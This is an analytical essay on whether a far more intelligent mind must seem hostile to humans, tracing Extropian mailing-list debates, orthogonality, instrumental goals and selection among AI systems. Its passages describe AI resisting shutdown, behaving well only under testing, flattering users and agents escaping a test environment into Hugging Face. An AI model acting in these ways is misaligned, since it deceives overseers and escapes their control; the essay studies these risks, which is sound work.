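# Must a mind far more intelligent than ours seem hostile to us?

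## The claim and what would refute it

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that any mind far more intelligent than a human will look hostile to humans because of the pressures that produce it. Under *Darwinian dynamics* (selection among agents that copy themselves with variation), traits that help copies persist and spread become more common. Under *Smithian dynamics* (market competition and exchange among self-interested agents, named after Adam Smith), successful firms grow and unsuccessful ones close. These writers argue that a mind shaped by such pressures will put its own growth first and treat people as an obstacle or raw material. Others answer that a difference in ability does not by itself cause hostility, and point to very unequal relationships in which the weaker side does well, such as that between mother and infant.

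A *superintelligence* is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create one would exist within thirty years. Much of the argument about how it would treat people dates from the following decade.

The example of a builder and an ant nest can illustrate the other terms. The builder wants to put a house where the nest is, and a digger goes through the nest. There is a large *capability gap* between the builder and the ants, meaning a difference in what each can understand, plan and bring about. The builder reads contracts and hires diggers, while the ants could not follow the plan even if someone explained it to them. *Hostility* means wanting another party to be harmed, or treating it as an enemy. The builder feels none, having never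 considered the ants. The builder shows *indifference*, which means giving another party's interests no weight, so that it may come to harm without anyone wishing it harm. If ants could form opinions, they would surely conclude that an enemy had attacked them. This is *perceived hostility*, the weaker party's judgement, correct or not, that the stronger one is an enemy. The ants might well think the same of a conservationist who dug up the nest to move it somewhere safe.

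The claim is that a mind far more intelligent than ours must seem hostile to us. People often argue over it as though it were about whether such a mind would hate us, but most of the reasoning in its favour is about indifference.

### The mailing lists

The argument took shape on the email lists of the Extropians. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) describes them as transhumanist futurists, centred in California, who wanted to develop every kind of technology as fast as possible. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. A later retrospective, *a double feature on the extropians*, lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky among the prominent members, and notes how much of today's debate about AI and human extinction was already present in 1996.

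In late August 1996, a thread called "Thinking about the future" turned to whether machines might displace people. In *Re: Thinking about the future*, Max More (1996), who ran the Extropy Institute, thought humans could be at risk if machine minds had "no regard for our interests". He wrote that people would keep a strong position as long as the machines needed them for physical work, but that minds in the computer networks could still commit large-scale extortion, so researchers ought to care about the values they built in. Anders Sandberg (1996), replying the next day, suspected that values would be hard to code and liked the idea of raising an AI like a child.

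Bostrom then suggested that a single malicious machine could probably annihilate humanity within decades. Dan Clemmensen (September 1996) thought weeks more likely. He added that malice was unnecessary, because a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity "as a side effect" unless it had the active preservation of humanity as a goal. The analogy of the builder and the ants makes the same point.

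Against this, Eric Watt Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, argued that wiping out civilisation would get in the way of nearly everything else a superintelligence might want to do. Its other projects would outweigh a taste for destruction, much as most people's interest in sex and money outweighs their bloodlust. Forste asked for solid counterarguments, and Clemmensen replied on 4 September 1996 with the example of a machine that decides its goals are best served by increasing its computing capacity as much as possible. Such a machine has no taste for destruction, so there is nothing for its other projects to outweigh.

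The Darwinian version came a day later, in Eugene Leitl's *Re: The Joys of Flesh* (1996), a reply to list members who said they liked having bodies. "You might have no choice," he told them. They were assuming that minds beyond the human would be actively benign and would leave people enough to live on. Leitl expected something closer to an ecosystem, in which the machines would first use up the easily reached material in the asteroid belt and the outer solar system, then take the planets apart. At best, humans would be *uploaded* for free, their minds transferred into computers. He expected competition because computation needs matter and energy, which are limited, and an entity that uses some of its computing to simulate a pleasant body may lose to one that does not.

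On 8 September Tim Robbins (1996), in *Darwinian Extropy*, quoted those lines, credited them to "Max Moore" and attacked them. The next day Robbins corrected the attribution to Leitl. Anyone who reads only the thread's first message will therefore attribute the list's bleakest opinion to a man who held a much milder one.

Robbins objected that designers would build in benign behaviour from the start. He also argued that if advanced minds were insatiable, some earlier civilisation should already have consumed every star system, unless humanity happened to be the first to think of it. Nor, he argued, does selection simply reward efficiency, or evolution would have stopped at the bacterium, and he saw no reason why a far more complex mind should have a bacterium's motives. Writing as an economist, he added that people are not efficient either. Maasai herders, for example, do not strive to become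 New York stockbrokers, although stockbrokers have more resources and live longer.

The point about efficiency is sound. Selection favours whatever spreads, and a peacock's tail spreads because peahens like it. But this supports Robbins's case less than he supposed, since a machine lineage that spreads by some extravagant and inefficient route may still need the planet. Responding to Robbins's point about design in the same thread, Clemmensen doubted that the first design would matter much, because a superintelligence would control its own development from then on. Two days later Sandberg quoted Hanson's argument that a star system's values are those of its many components, some of which will always want to expand even if most do not. Clemmensen objected, in a passage Hanson quoted in his answer of 10 September 1996, that this assumes more than one superintelligence per star system. At the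 end of the month Leitl still thought that, with mass and energy scarce, "a need for expansion seems logical".

Two years later Leitl and Yudkowsky argued about this again, and in late 1998 Yudkowsky tried to list the assumptions on which they differed. "Singularity" here is Vinge's word for the moment when machines overtake people and prediction becomes hard. Yudkowsky wrote the summary of Leitl's side.

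| Point at issue | Leitl | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals after the Singularity | Many entities with conflicting goals, some of them trying to destroy or consume others | No competition, because morality is objective and the goals of very intelligent minds converge on it |
| Evolution | Nearly always the best way to make a robust, efficient process | The best method available without intelligence, and far inferior to what a superintelligence can do |
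| Deliberate design | Fragile at every level of intelligence, since the failure of any part destroys the whole | Fragile when humans do it, because they are slow and attend to one thing at a time |

Leitl's best point in that exchange was that a solar system filled with orderly copies of one mind might not stay stable, because some part of one copy could "grow frisky" and spread quickly through the rest. Yudkowsky replied that the complexity of such accidental attackers grows only with the logarithm of the available computing power, so defence continues to require few resources unless somebody attacks on purpose. He did not derive the logarithmic relationship.

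By September 2000 the question had become the title of a thread, "Why would AI want to be friendly?" One member, J. R. Molloy, proposed that machines would want to be friendly because friendliness is the intelligent course. Leitl (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, called this irrelevant. He argued that humans are intelligent and are still the biggest predators on the planet, because intelligence lets them pursue their ends on a grander scale. The example refutes Molloy but gives less support to the opposite view. Leitl partly conceded this when he added that cats or weasels in the same position would have behaved worse. If a weasel with human powers would be crueller than a human, then character matters apart from intelligence.

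Later the same day Leitl noted that Yudkowsky refused to use evolutionary algorithms (programs that breed and select candidate solutions) to build an AI. Leitl thought this wise, since a mind produced that way was "extremely unlikely to be friendly". As Leitl understood it, Yudkowsky planned instead to guide one machine to superintelligence under careful control, and this "pet god" would then occupy the niche and keep everyone else out. Leitl did not expect this to last, because a mind that keeps rewriting itself gives natural selection many ways to act on it. Earlier that year Leitl had granted that some advanced minds might be moral, but argued that "darwinistic noise" would also produce less moral ones, any one of which could spread across a galaxy in about a million years.

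Most of this is about selection, but markets came up on the lists too, often as a source of comfort. In a passage that Clemmensen quoted, Forste pointed out that a superintelligence can only compute, and that to act in the world it would need a vast network of sensors and moving parts, which would be wasteful to build from nothing. This is close to what economists call comparative advantage, the reason a party that is worse at everything can still have something worth buying. The combined claim, that Darwinian and Smithian pressures both push a superintelligence towards apparent hostility, has no identifiable author.

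### Three steps

With the history set aside, the argument runs as follows.

1. Competition shapes any very capable agent.
2. Agents that competition has shaped disregard humans or harm them.
3. Humans perceive such agents as hostile.

The weak point of step 1 is that selection needs something to select among. Yudkowsky made this point in 2004, listing what noticeable selection pressure requires: limited resources, frequent death to free them up, competing types with heritable traits, substantial variation both in the traits and in reproductive success, a correlation between the two, and many generations. Perry Metzger (2004) replied line by line in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, disputing nearly every item. He argued that many single-celled organisms evolve despite having no fixed lifespan, that companies and investment strategies evolve without genes, and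 that slight advantages suffice through what he called the "compound interest effect". The arithmetic supports this last point: if one type multiplies 1% faster per generation than its rival, the ratio of its population to the rival's grows about 145-fold over 500 generations.

Metzger was right about the genes and about the compounding. But he assumed there would be "multiple competing actors", which Clemmensen had questioned in 1996. Hanson then thought that no AI would be far ahead of the others, so they could police one another. A reply of 4 September 1996 pointed out that an AI which found a radical improvement to its own design could use the added intelligence to find the next, and pull ahead of the others. The matter is still open. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge described the single dominant AI as a case people more or less understand, but said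 they have almost no idea about a world of many AIs.

Even with many AIs, whether they become selfish depends partly on who selects them. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, argues that people with foresight can select machines for docility, as breeders did with farm animals, and that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish machines as long as the buyers are human. It accepts, as the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks also argues, that machines that reproduce and compete without human supervision could be gravely dangerous.

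Step 2 can fail in more than one way. Competition sometimes rewards cooperation, which was Forste's point. A product of selection may also end up wanting something other than the outcome selection favoured. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, gives the example of contraception. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex spreads genes, and humans found a way to have the pleasure without having children. Agar uses this example to show how hard a clever creature is to control, but it is equally evidence against the idea that whatever competition produces must go on maximising its own growth.

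Disregard may also be harmless. In an essay from about 1992, *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, Paul Fernhout suggested that algae, roaches, sparrows and badgers might do quite well under the "benign neglect" of intelligent machines, which would have more interesting things to do than exterminate them. He was less sure about people, whose needs overlap more with those of the machines. Indifference therefore does damage only if the two parties want the same things or one occupies space the other wants to build on.

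Step 3 looks like the safest, but it can fail because people only perceive hostility in what they notice. Leitl, describing uploading, doubted that anyone would know the difference if the machine anaesthetised them, scanned them destructively and deleted their short-term memory. In a message that Forste quoted, Bostrom imagined a machine that steers a whole society by subtle suggestions while appearing perfectly decent and concerned for everyone's welfare. In cases like these the claim would be false because the superintelligence looks friendly throughout, but that wouldn't be reassuring, since it still does as it pleases with people.

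### Harm without hatred

Another argument leads to much the same fear without assuming competition among machines. It rests on two ideas that Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence* (2014).

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a brilliant mind could care only about computing digits of pi. The thesis contradicts Molloy, who thought intelligence brought friendliness with it, and Yudkowsky's 1998 view that the goals of intelligent minds converge.

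*Convergent instrumental goals* are subgoals, such as survival and control of resources, that help with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the case for them in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", before Bostrom took it up. The pi machine, for example, computes no more digits if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more processors and electricity, because they would let it compute more digits. A machine whose goal was to prove theorems or make paperclips would have the same reasons. Humans matter to such a machine because they might interfere with it and because they occupy and are made of useful matter. In the passage Agar quotes, Bostrom says that people might constitute threats and "certainly constitute physical resources".

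The machine in this reasoning never wishes anyone ill. Yudkowsky, by then one of the best-known pessimists about AI, wrote in a line Agar also quotes that such an AI would feel neither hatred nor love for you, but could put your atoms to some other use. Agar compares the machine to someone who sprays the ants on a kitchen bench and probably feels no hatred for them.

So a reader who rejects step 1 has not yet answered the worry, because a machine that never had a rival could still reach step 2 through its own planning. But the orthogonality thesis is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim. If almost any goal can go with great intelligence, then so can *benevolence*, which means giving another party's interests weight for their own sake. A benevolent superintelligence might want resources and security as much as any other, but to help the people it cares about. Someone who still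 holds that hostility is inevitable has to argue that such minds are possible but cannot last, and that argument again depends on competition.

### Must, will probably, may

The evidence needed to refute the claim depends on whether it says "must", "will probably" or "may". "A superintelligence *must* seem hostile" covers every possible case, so one sound counterexample refutes it. "A superintelligence *will probably* seem hostile" can be true despite exceptions, as long as they are a minority. "A superintelligence *may* seem hostile" is very hard to refute, and it can still be reason enough for caution.

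Writers shift between these claims. Leitl began in 1996 with "I suspect", but by 2002, in *Re: Extreme camping*, he thought the conversion of people's land into computing matter "seems rather unavoidable on the long run", which comes close to "must". *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) more cautiously presents the evolutionary loss of what people value as a set of scenarios. Agar accuses Bostrom of a related shift in his later work. In Agar's view, Bostrom's thought experiments show that humans could do little *if* a superintelligence formed the goal of exterminating them, but not that it is likely to form that goal.

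To support "will probably", each of the three steps must also be more likely than one might expect. If each has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, which is barely enough for "probably". The conclusion is at least that likely, since people might also come to see a superintelligence as hostile by another path, such as the pi machine's.

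Nobody can produce a well-behaved superintelligence as a counterexample, so people cite *benign asymmetric relationships*, in which one party is far more capable and the weaker party is still treated well. Strictly, these cases cannot refute a claim about superintelligence, but they can refute the general rule behind it, that a much more capable party with a competitive past treats weaker parties badly and looks like an enemy to them. Without that rule, nothing supports the "must" in the claim. A good counterexample to the rule therefore needs a wide gap in capability, a stronger party shaped by competition, and a weaker party that does well and does not regard the stronger one as an enemy.

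The first of two doubts about every such case is that the known gaps are much smaller. In 1996 Bostrom was already discussing a machine a million times faster than any human brain, a far larger gap than the one between a mother and her child. Whether this matters depends on why the stronger party treats the weaker one well. If it does so because the weaker party can pay, resist or leave, the protection shrinks as the gap widens. If it simply cares about the weaker party, there is no obvious reason why the size of the gap should matter.

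The other doubt is that the goodwill we know of evolved, for reasons that may not apply to a machine. Parents who looked after their young left more descendants, but a machine shares no genes with any child. This is a serious objection, but the same reasoning applies to hostility. A forum essay, also called *the selfish machine*, argues that selfishness and aggression are products of natural selection too, and that people are tempted to project them onto computers that never went through it. Anyone who says a machine will lack our evolved kindness needs to explain how it would acquire our evolved greed. One explanation is convergent instrumental goals, and the other is that natural selection will act on the machines themselves.

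## Natural selection among AI systems

Natural selection needs neither genes nor living things. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

1. The members of a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Later members resemble the earlier ones from which they derive (inheritance).
3. Some variants leave more copies or descendants than others because of how they differ (differences in reproduction).

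Where all three conditions hold, the traits of the fastest-spreading variants become more common. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, finds all three among AI systems.

Hendrycks expects variation among AI systems because armies, companies and private users want different things, and because a varied group usually decides better than any one member. He doesn't think the benefit of variety would give AI systems a reason to keep humans around, since a jury of adults and toddlers is no better than a jury of adults. Inheritance occurs because developers build new models out of old ones. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked last time. Systems also differ in how much they reproduce, because firms and users copy some far more than others. Hendrycks gives an example from ordinary software, in which Google's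 Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer and Microsoft then built its next browser on the technology behind Chrome.

These conditions are so easy to meet that they prove little by themselves. Hendrycks's examples of things that meet them include musical genres and car designs, which people don't generally fear. He argues that AI systems are different because they can act on their own, may come to operate without people, and compete with people directly. His argument also depends on a second premise, that selection tends to produce selfishness.

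Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother will then mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to two AI systems, one with the rule "don't break the law" and the other with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second system can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal, so over time it will earn more for its owner. He also compares a system that is simple to switch off with one so embedded in a company's daily work that stopping it would be very disruptive. Managers are much more likely to switch off the first, so the second can survive even if nobody designed it to resist being shut down.

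Hendrycks expects all this to happen fast, because the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, and a human lifetime could hold millions or billions of AI generations. He also thinks competition has been eroding safety for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect, but developers later moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are harder to understand. This history supports him only in part, because it shows developers giving up their understanding of a machine, which is dangerous in itself, but does not show them accepting a machine that disobeys them.

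### Would kindness last?

Evolution has also produced creatures that help one another. Vampire bats, for instance, regurgitate blood for companions that failed to feed that night. Hendrycks reviews the known causes of such behaviour and argues that none of them would protect humans from machines.

Animals that help others in expectation of a return, a behavior called reciprocity, have no reason to help those that can offer nothing. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and a far more capable machine would have as little to gain from cooperating with people. Helping relatives spreads when the relative's benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. (Hendrycks prints this inequality backwards, but his point still holds.) Humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI, and AI systems would be much more closely related to each other than to humans. Groups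 of cooperators can also displace other groups, but this produces kindness within the group and viciousness toward outsiders, as among chimpanzees. A group of machines would have no reason to admit humans who only slowed it down.

Hendrycks thinks more intelligent machines might be more moral, but points out that this protects people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and machines that know them act on them. A machine that believed it should maximise pleasure might decide to replace people with something that needs less space and energy to be happy.

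These arguments explain why selection would not create kindness towards humans, but they leave open whether it would remove kindness that people had built in. That depends on how much the kindness puts an AI system at a disadvantage in competition with others. If there is no disadvantage, selection would not remove it.

Even a small growth disadvantage can leave AI systems that help humans outnumbered, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 99% of AI systems, the helpers, spend some of their effort on human welfare and so grow in number by 9% a period. The remaining 1%, the growers, put all their effort into growth and increase by 10%. The ratio of growers to helpers then rises by a factor of 1.10/1.09, or about 1.0092, every period. It starts at 1 to 99, so the two groups are equal after ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.09) periods, which is about 503. After roughly another 503, the growers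 make up 99% of the total. The groups become equal in about five centuries if a period is a year, and in less than a year and a half if it is a day.

No grower interferes with a helper in this example, and the helpers multiply more than a billion-billion-fold by the time the growers catch up. Matter and electricity would run short long before then, and one group could then grow only at the other's expense.

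### What competition could remove

In his 2004 paper on human evolution, Bostrom distinguished two ways of losing an evolutionary competition. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may keep their numbers while their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards zero. He considered even the second outcome a disaster, because the winners would consume resources that the losers could have used for something worthwhile.

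His paper contains two scenarios. In one, which he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, human minds that have moved into computers make many copies of themselves and begin to rent abilities they used to have. A mind that can buy time on an arithmetic module no longer needs to know arithmetic. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to make its decisions. Minds that keep doing these things themselves slowly lose out to more efficient ones. The result could be a rich and highly complex society with no conscious beings to enjoy the wealth. In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Jokes, love, sport and philosophy have disappeared because they gave no economic advantage.

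Bostrom argues that human history does not refute this, even though people dance, tell jokes and are richer than ever, because we live in an unusual period. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. People also reproduce slowly, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations, which leaves a surplus for leisure. A mind in a computer could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would need no childhood. Such a population might double in days, and average income would then fall to subsistence.

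Bostrom also considers whether music and humour might survive as forms of extravagant display, like the peacock's tail. He doubts it, because much display in nature serves to attract mates, which a self-copying mind does not need, and because an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would take fewer resources than such display.

Bostrom claims only that nobody has a strong reason to think these scenarios will or won't happen. The scenarios don't depend on an enemy. He does worry that the more efficient agents might rob the others or influence governments to pass laws in their favour, but people living through the outsourcing might notice little except that services kept getting cheaper. The scenarios are a good reason to fear unrestrained competition, but they are weak evidence that its products must look hostile.

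Bostrom thinks it would be very hard to prevent this outcome by stopping growers from ever arising. Error-correcting codes can eliminate copying mistakes, but minds also change when they learn or combine with others, and some people alive today would happily become growers. He prefers to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind we value.

In the illustration, suppose people withdraw 2% of the growers each period. The growers then multiply by 1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078, so they grow by 7.8% while the helpers grow by 9%, and the result reverses.

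| Periods | Growers' share, nobody intervenes | Growers' share, people withdraw 2% a period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 250 | 9% | 0.06% |
| 503 | 50% | 0.004% |
| 1,006 | 99% | less than 0.0001% |

People would not even need to withdraw 2%. Anything above about 0.91% is enough, because at that rate both groups grow equally fast.

Bostrom argues that withdrawing growers works only if everyone does it. If two countries start with equal populations of AI systems and only one withdraws its growers, then after 503 periods the lax country has about twice as many systems as the strict one, and its lead is widening. The strict country must either relax its policy or become insignificant. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It might be a democratic world government, a benevolent superintelligence,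 or a moral code that everyone shares and enforces. He admits that creating one could also lead to an oppressive regime that was global and permanent.

"Only" is probably too strong, because Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, names three things that could each in principle stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If defence is easy enough, the strict country in the example will still be smaller, but it can do as it likes within its borders. Hendrycks also suggests a coalition of AI systems that restrains selfish ones, much as human groups band together against a would-be tyrant. He concedes that it would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and that it would be catastrophic if the coalition turned against humans.

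Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Nearly everyone ended up a farmer, although hardly anyone would have chosen it. The hunter-gatherers whose land they took presumably did see them as enemies, which gives some support to the claim that the products of competition look hostile. But the farmers were no more intelligent than the people they displaced, and they looked hostile because they fought them for land.

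### People as breeders

In *The Selfish Machine*, a direct reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use what the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith calls "Darwinian spaces", whose dimensions include how faithfully a population copies itself and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Typical cases of natural selection lie in one region of such a space, and marginal cases lie further out. Boudry and Friederich place AI systems far from wild animals on at least three dimensions.

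| Dimension | Typical wild animals | AI systems so far |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Random changes, mostly small | Engineers, who often make large changes on purpose |
| Inheritance | From parents | From earlier models and also from competitors' models |
| What decides which variants spread | Survival and mating, with nobody planning the outcome | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

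The first two rows matter less than the last. Bacteria also pass genes between lineages, as the two philosophers note, and they still evolve. If anything, borrowing between companies would help a harmful but profitable trait spread.

The last row is the most important because it makes AI development look like domestication. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems fully meet this test, while house cats only half meet it, since most choose their own mates. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered offspring. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and it has produced meek and obedient dogs.

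Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two ways. He relies on the minimal definition to show that selection applies to AI, they say, but then predicts selfishness from how blind selection works. This seems right to me as a criticism of the inference, since the lions and parasites he uses as examples all come from the wild, where selection is blind.

Hendrycks anticipates the objection in an appendix, where he argues that people who select AI systems are under competitive pressure themselves, so they mostly choose what keeps them competitive. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Whether he or his critics are right depends on how freely companies and armies can choose the traits they want in AI systems, as breeders do with dogs.

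### Companies and armies

Companies choosing which AI systems to keep face more competitive pressure than breeders choosing the gentlest puppies, because a company that withdraws its most profitable system may lose its customers to a rival that does not. Boudry and Friederich answer that customers often want safe products, as air passengers do, and that competition then favours safety.

Armies have no customers, but in the essay version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry argues that even hostile states that want killer robots have no use for ones that pursue their own desires and might kill their makers. This is a good reason to think that no government will select for disloyalty, though governments may still accept a risk of it. Hendrycks imagines leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they make them more autonomous, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they don't.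 Such leaders might well choose more autonomy.

A weapon that is loyal to its owners is still dangerous to other people. The two philosophers say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army that selects machines for lethality has full control over their reproduction. The people attacked by such a machine would be right to regard it as an enemy, but its hostility would come from the people who ordered it, and a much less intelligent machine could be just as hostile.

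Breeders can also get rid of a dog that bites, but Hendrycks points out that people may depend too heavily on an AI system to remove it by the time they discover its flaws. In the illustration, this would lower the rate of withdrawal. If the rate fell below 0.91% a period, the growers would outcompete the other systems after all.

Developers do not fully understand how their models work, but for most of history breeders knew nothing of genetics either, and they managed, apart from accidents such as potatoes that turned out poisonous. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a potato cannot tell that someone is testing it. A machine that understands how people select might behave well during the test and differently afterwards, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions only during inspections.

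Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because a machine would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish. This is a good objection to the claim that deception is the origin of selfishness, but selection needs only a few machines that are already selfish and hide it. Suppose one grower in a hundred passes every check, so nobody withdraws it. These hidden growers begin as 0.01% of the population and draw level with the helpers after about 1,007 periods, twice as long as growers would take if none were withdrawn.

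The calculation assumes that the checks never improve, and the two philosophers say they know of no compelling reason to expect designers to be fooled for so many generations. Human history gives some reason to worry, though. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, because people with such tendencies usually restrain themselves when they might be caught. That restraint is still valuable, and most societies rely on it a good deal. But it protects people only as long as they can catch and punish offenders, and they might not be able to do that with a superintelligence.

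### Selection for pleasing people

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees with Boudry and Friederich and goes further. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or die, and evolution has given it internal warnings that help it avoid fatal dangers. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Heylighen thinks all values began with such mechanisms. A language model (an AI system that learns to continue text) does not rebuild itself. Staff at a data centre keep it running, and if the power fails, it stops. Its users give it its goals. Users also keep the models they find useful, and developers speed up this selection by training models on people's ratings of their answers. Heylighen concludes that this pressure makes AI submissive rather than selfish or dominant.

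Hendrycks's argument can still hold if a language model lacks a drive to survive, because his kind of selfishness requires no drives. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer without wanting to. The origin of a goal also matters little. The machine that computes digits of pi has a reason to prevent people from switching it off even if a user gave it the task. One of Boudry's readers also remarks that developers have moved on from chatbots that wait for a question to agents that pursue a goal over longer periods.

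Heylighen's argument against the pi machine is that a mind with one overriding goal would have too many possibilities to consider. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves a turn for 60 turns, allows 30^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, which no computer could ever search. Real minds cope because they use a large mixture of values to judge what is relevant, and language models absorb such a mixture from human writing. He concludes that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose using human flesh.

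Heylighen's chess example works against his argument. Deep Blue had a single goal and beat the world champion without searching every sequence of moves. It needed to judge well which moves lead to winning, but it didn't need a variety of values. Heylighen could reply, correctly, that the real world is far more open than a chessboard. That makes single-minded planning harder for everyone, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence couldn't do it well enough to be dangerous.

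His observation about pleasing people is more useful, and he acknowledges that a machine that pleases its users may also confirm their delusions. He cites cases in which people became paranoid, developed psychosis or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their thinking. In 2023, Hendrycks had listed the same tendency among the traits likely to spread. He wrote that being useful helps a product spread, but so does merely *appearing* useful, and that a person who rewards a model for telling the truth is really rewarding it for saying what that person believes.

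Heylighen and Hendrycks agree about the behaviour, but Heylighen calls flattery the opposite of selfishness and Hendrycks calls it an example of selfishness. Hendrycks uses the word very broadly. He applies it to a machine so charming that people cannot bear to switch it off, and to one that puts people out of work without knowing what a human is, a standard that would also make a power loom selfish.

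Selection for pleasing people may produce only the appearance of benevolence, because users and developers can select only on what they notice. A machine that cares about people will please them, but so will one that cares only about approval, or one that has some other goal and finds it useful to be liked. When people can check the result, as when a program either runs or crashes, the easiest way to please them is often to help them. But the wider the capability gap, the less people can check, and the more easily a machine can please them without helping them. This kind of selection is therefore least trustworthy for a superintelligence.

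All three of these machines would seem friendly, however. As long as people decide which systems to copy, they will tend to copy the ones they like, so selection will work against systems that seem hostile. This is a serious objection to the claim that Darwinian selection must make a superintelligence seem hostile. Their seeming friendly is not much comfort, though, because people would have no easy way of telling which of the three they had bred.

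### When nobody is choosing

Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies varied, the systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. Selection would be blind again, and Hendrycks's prediction would apply. The philosophers borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled jungle in which millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes their offspring.

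Three biologists and AI researchers have since warned of "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, they argue that deception already emerges from training and that AI systems may soon use it to gain leverage over humans. Boudry replies that deception in nature always benefits something that replicates, such as a moth's genes, whereas a language model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's account. If flattery wins users, companies have a reason to train the next model the same way, so successful flattery does affect what spreads. This is a feedback loop, though not a feral one, because it runs through human decisions.

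The two sides are closer on policy, where Boudry supports the trio's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. He also offers some reassurance from biology: parasites almost never kill off their host populations, viruses often become less lethal, and docile AI systems could hunt down feral ones. The comparison with parasites holds only while the machines need us, because a parasite that destroys its hosts has nowhere to live. Machines that can run their own power stations don't have that reason to spare us.

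One of Boudry's readers objected that feral AI had already arrived, citing the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents did things that nobody had authorised, but to go feral, they would also have to keep copying themselves without human consent and pass on their differences to the copies. The swarm of short-lived computing environments that the reader describes is not a breeding population.

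Even escaped machines might not remain under blind selection. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligence would submit to such a clumsy process when it could plan its own development. If it had no rivals, it presumably wouldn't. But several superintelligences could each plan far ahead, and the ones that put growth first would still end up with most of the resources, just as the lax country outgrew the strict one. To avoid this, they would have to agree to limit their growth and find a way to enforce the agreement. Bostrom thought that advanced minds might do this by inspecting one another's motives and binding themselves permanently to an alliance. Any place for humans in such an alliance would depend on whether any of its members cared about them, or on what humans could offer in return.

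## Trade between very unequal partners

Two parties who care nothing for each other may still treat each other well if each has something the other wants to buy. In Adam Smith's example, the butcher, the brewer and the baker supply our dinner because it pays them to, and they would do so just as reliably if they disliked us. A superintelligence that was indifferent to people might likewise look after them in return for what they could make or do for it.

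People cite Smithian dynamics on both sides of the argument because anyone in a market who keeps paying more for something than it is worth also loses out. A bakery that keeps a slow baker out of loyalty has to charge more for its bread and may lose customers. Forste hoped in 1996 that a superintelligence would need people because it could only compute, but robots could remove that need. Economists have a more general argument for trade that applies even if the machine does everything better than any person.

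### Loaves and reports

A party has a *comparative advantage* in producing something if it gives up less of other goods to produce it than its partner does, even if it is worse at producing everything. Suppose a machine and a person can each spend an hour either baking or writing reports.

| | Loaves in an hour | Reports in an hour | Reports given up for one loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
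| Person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In an hour, the person can bake one loaf or write two reports. The machine bakes a hundred times faster and writes five hundred times faster, so in the time it takes to bake a loaf it could write ten reports. If they trade one loaf for five reports, both gain, even if neither likes the other. The person ends an hour of baking with five reports instead of two. The machine gets a loaf for 18 seconds of writing instead of 36 seconds of baking.

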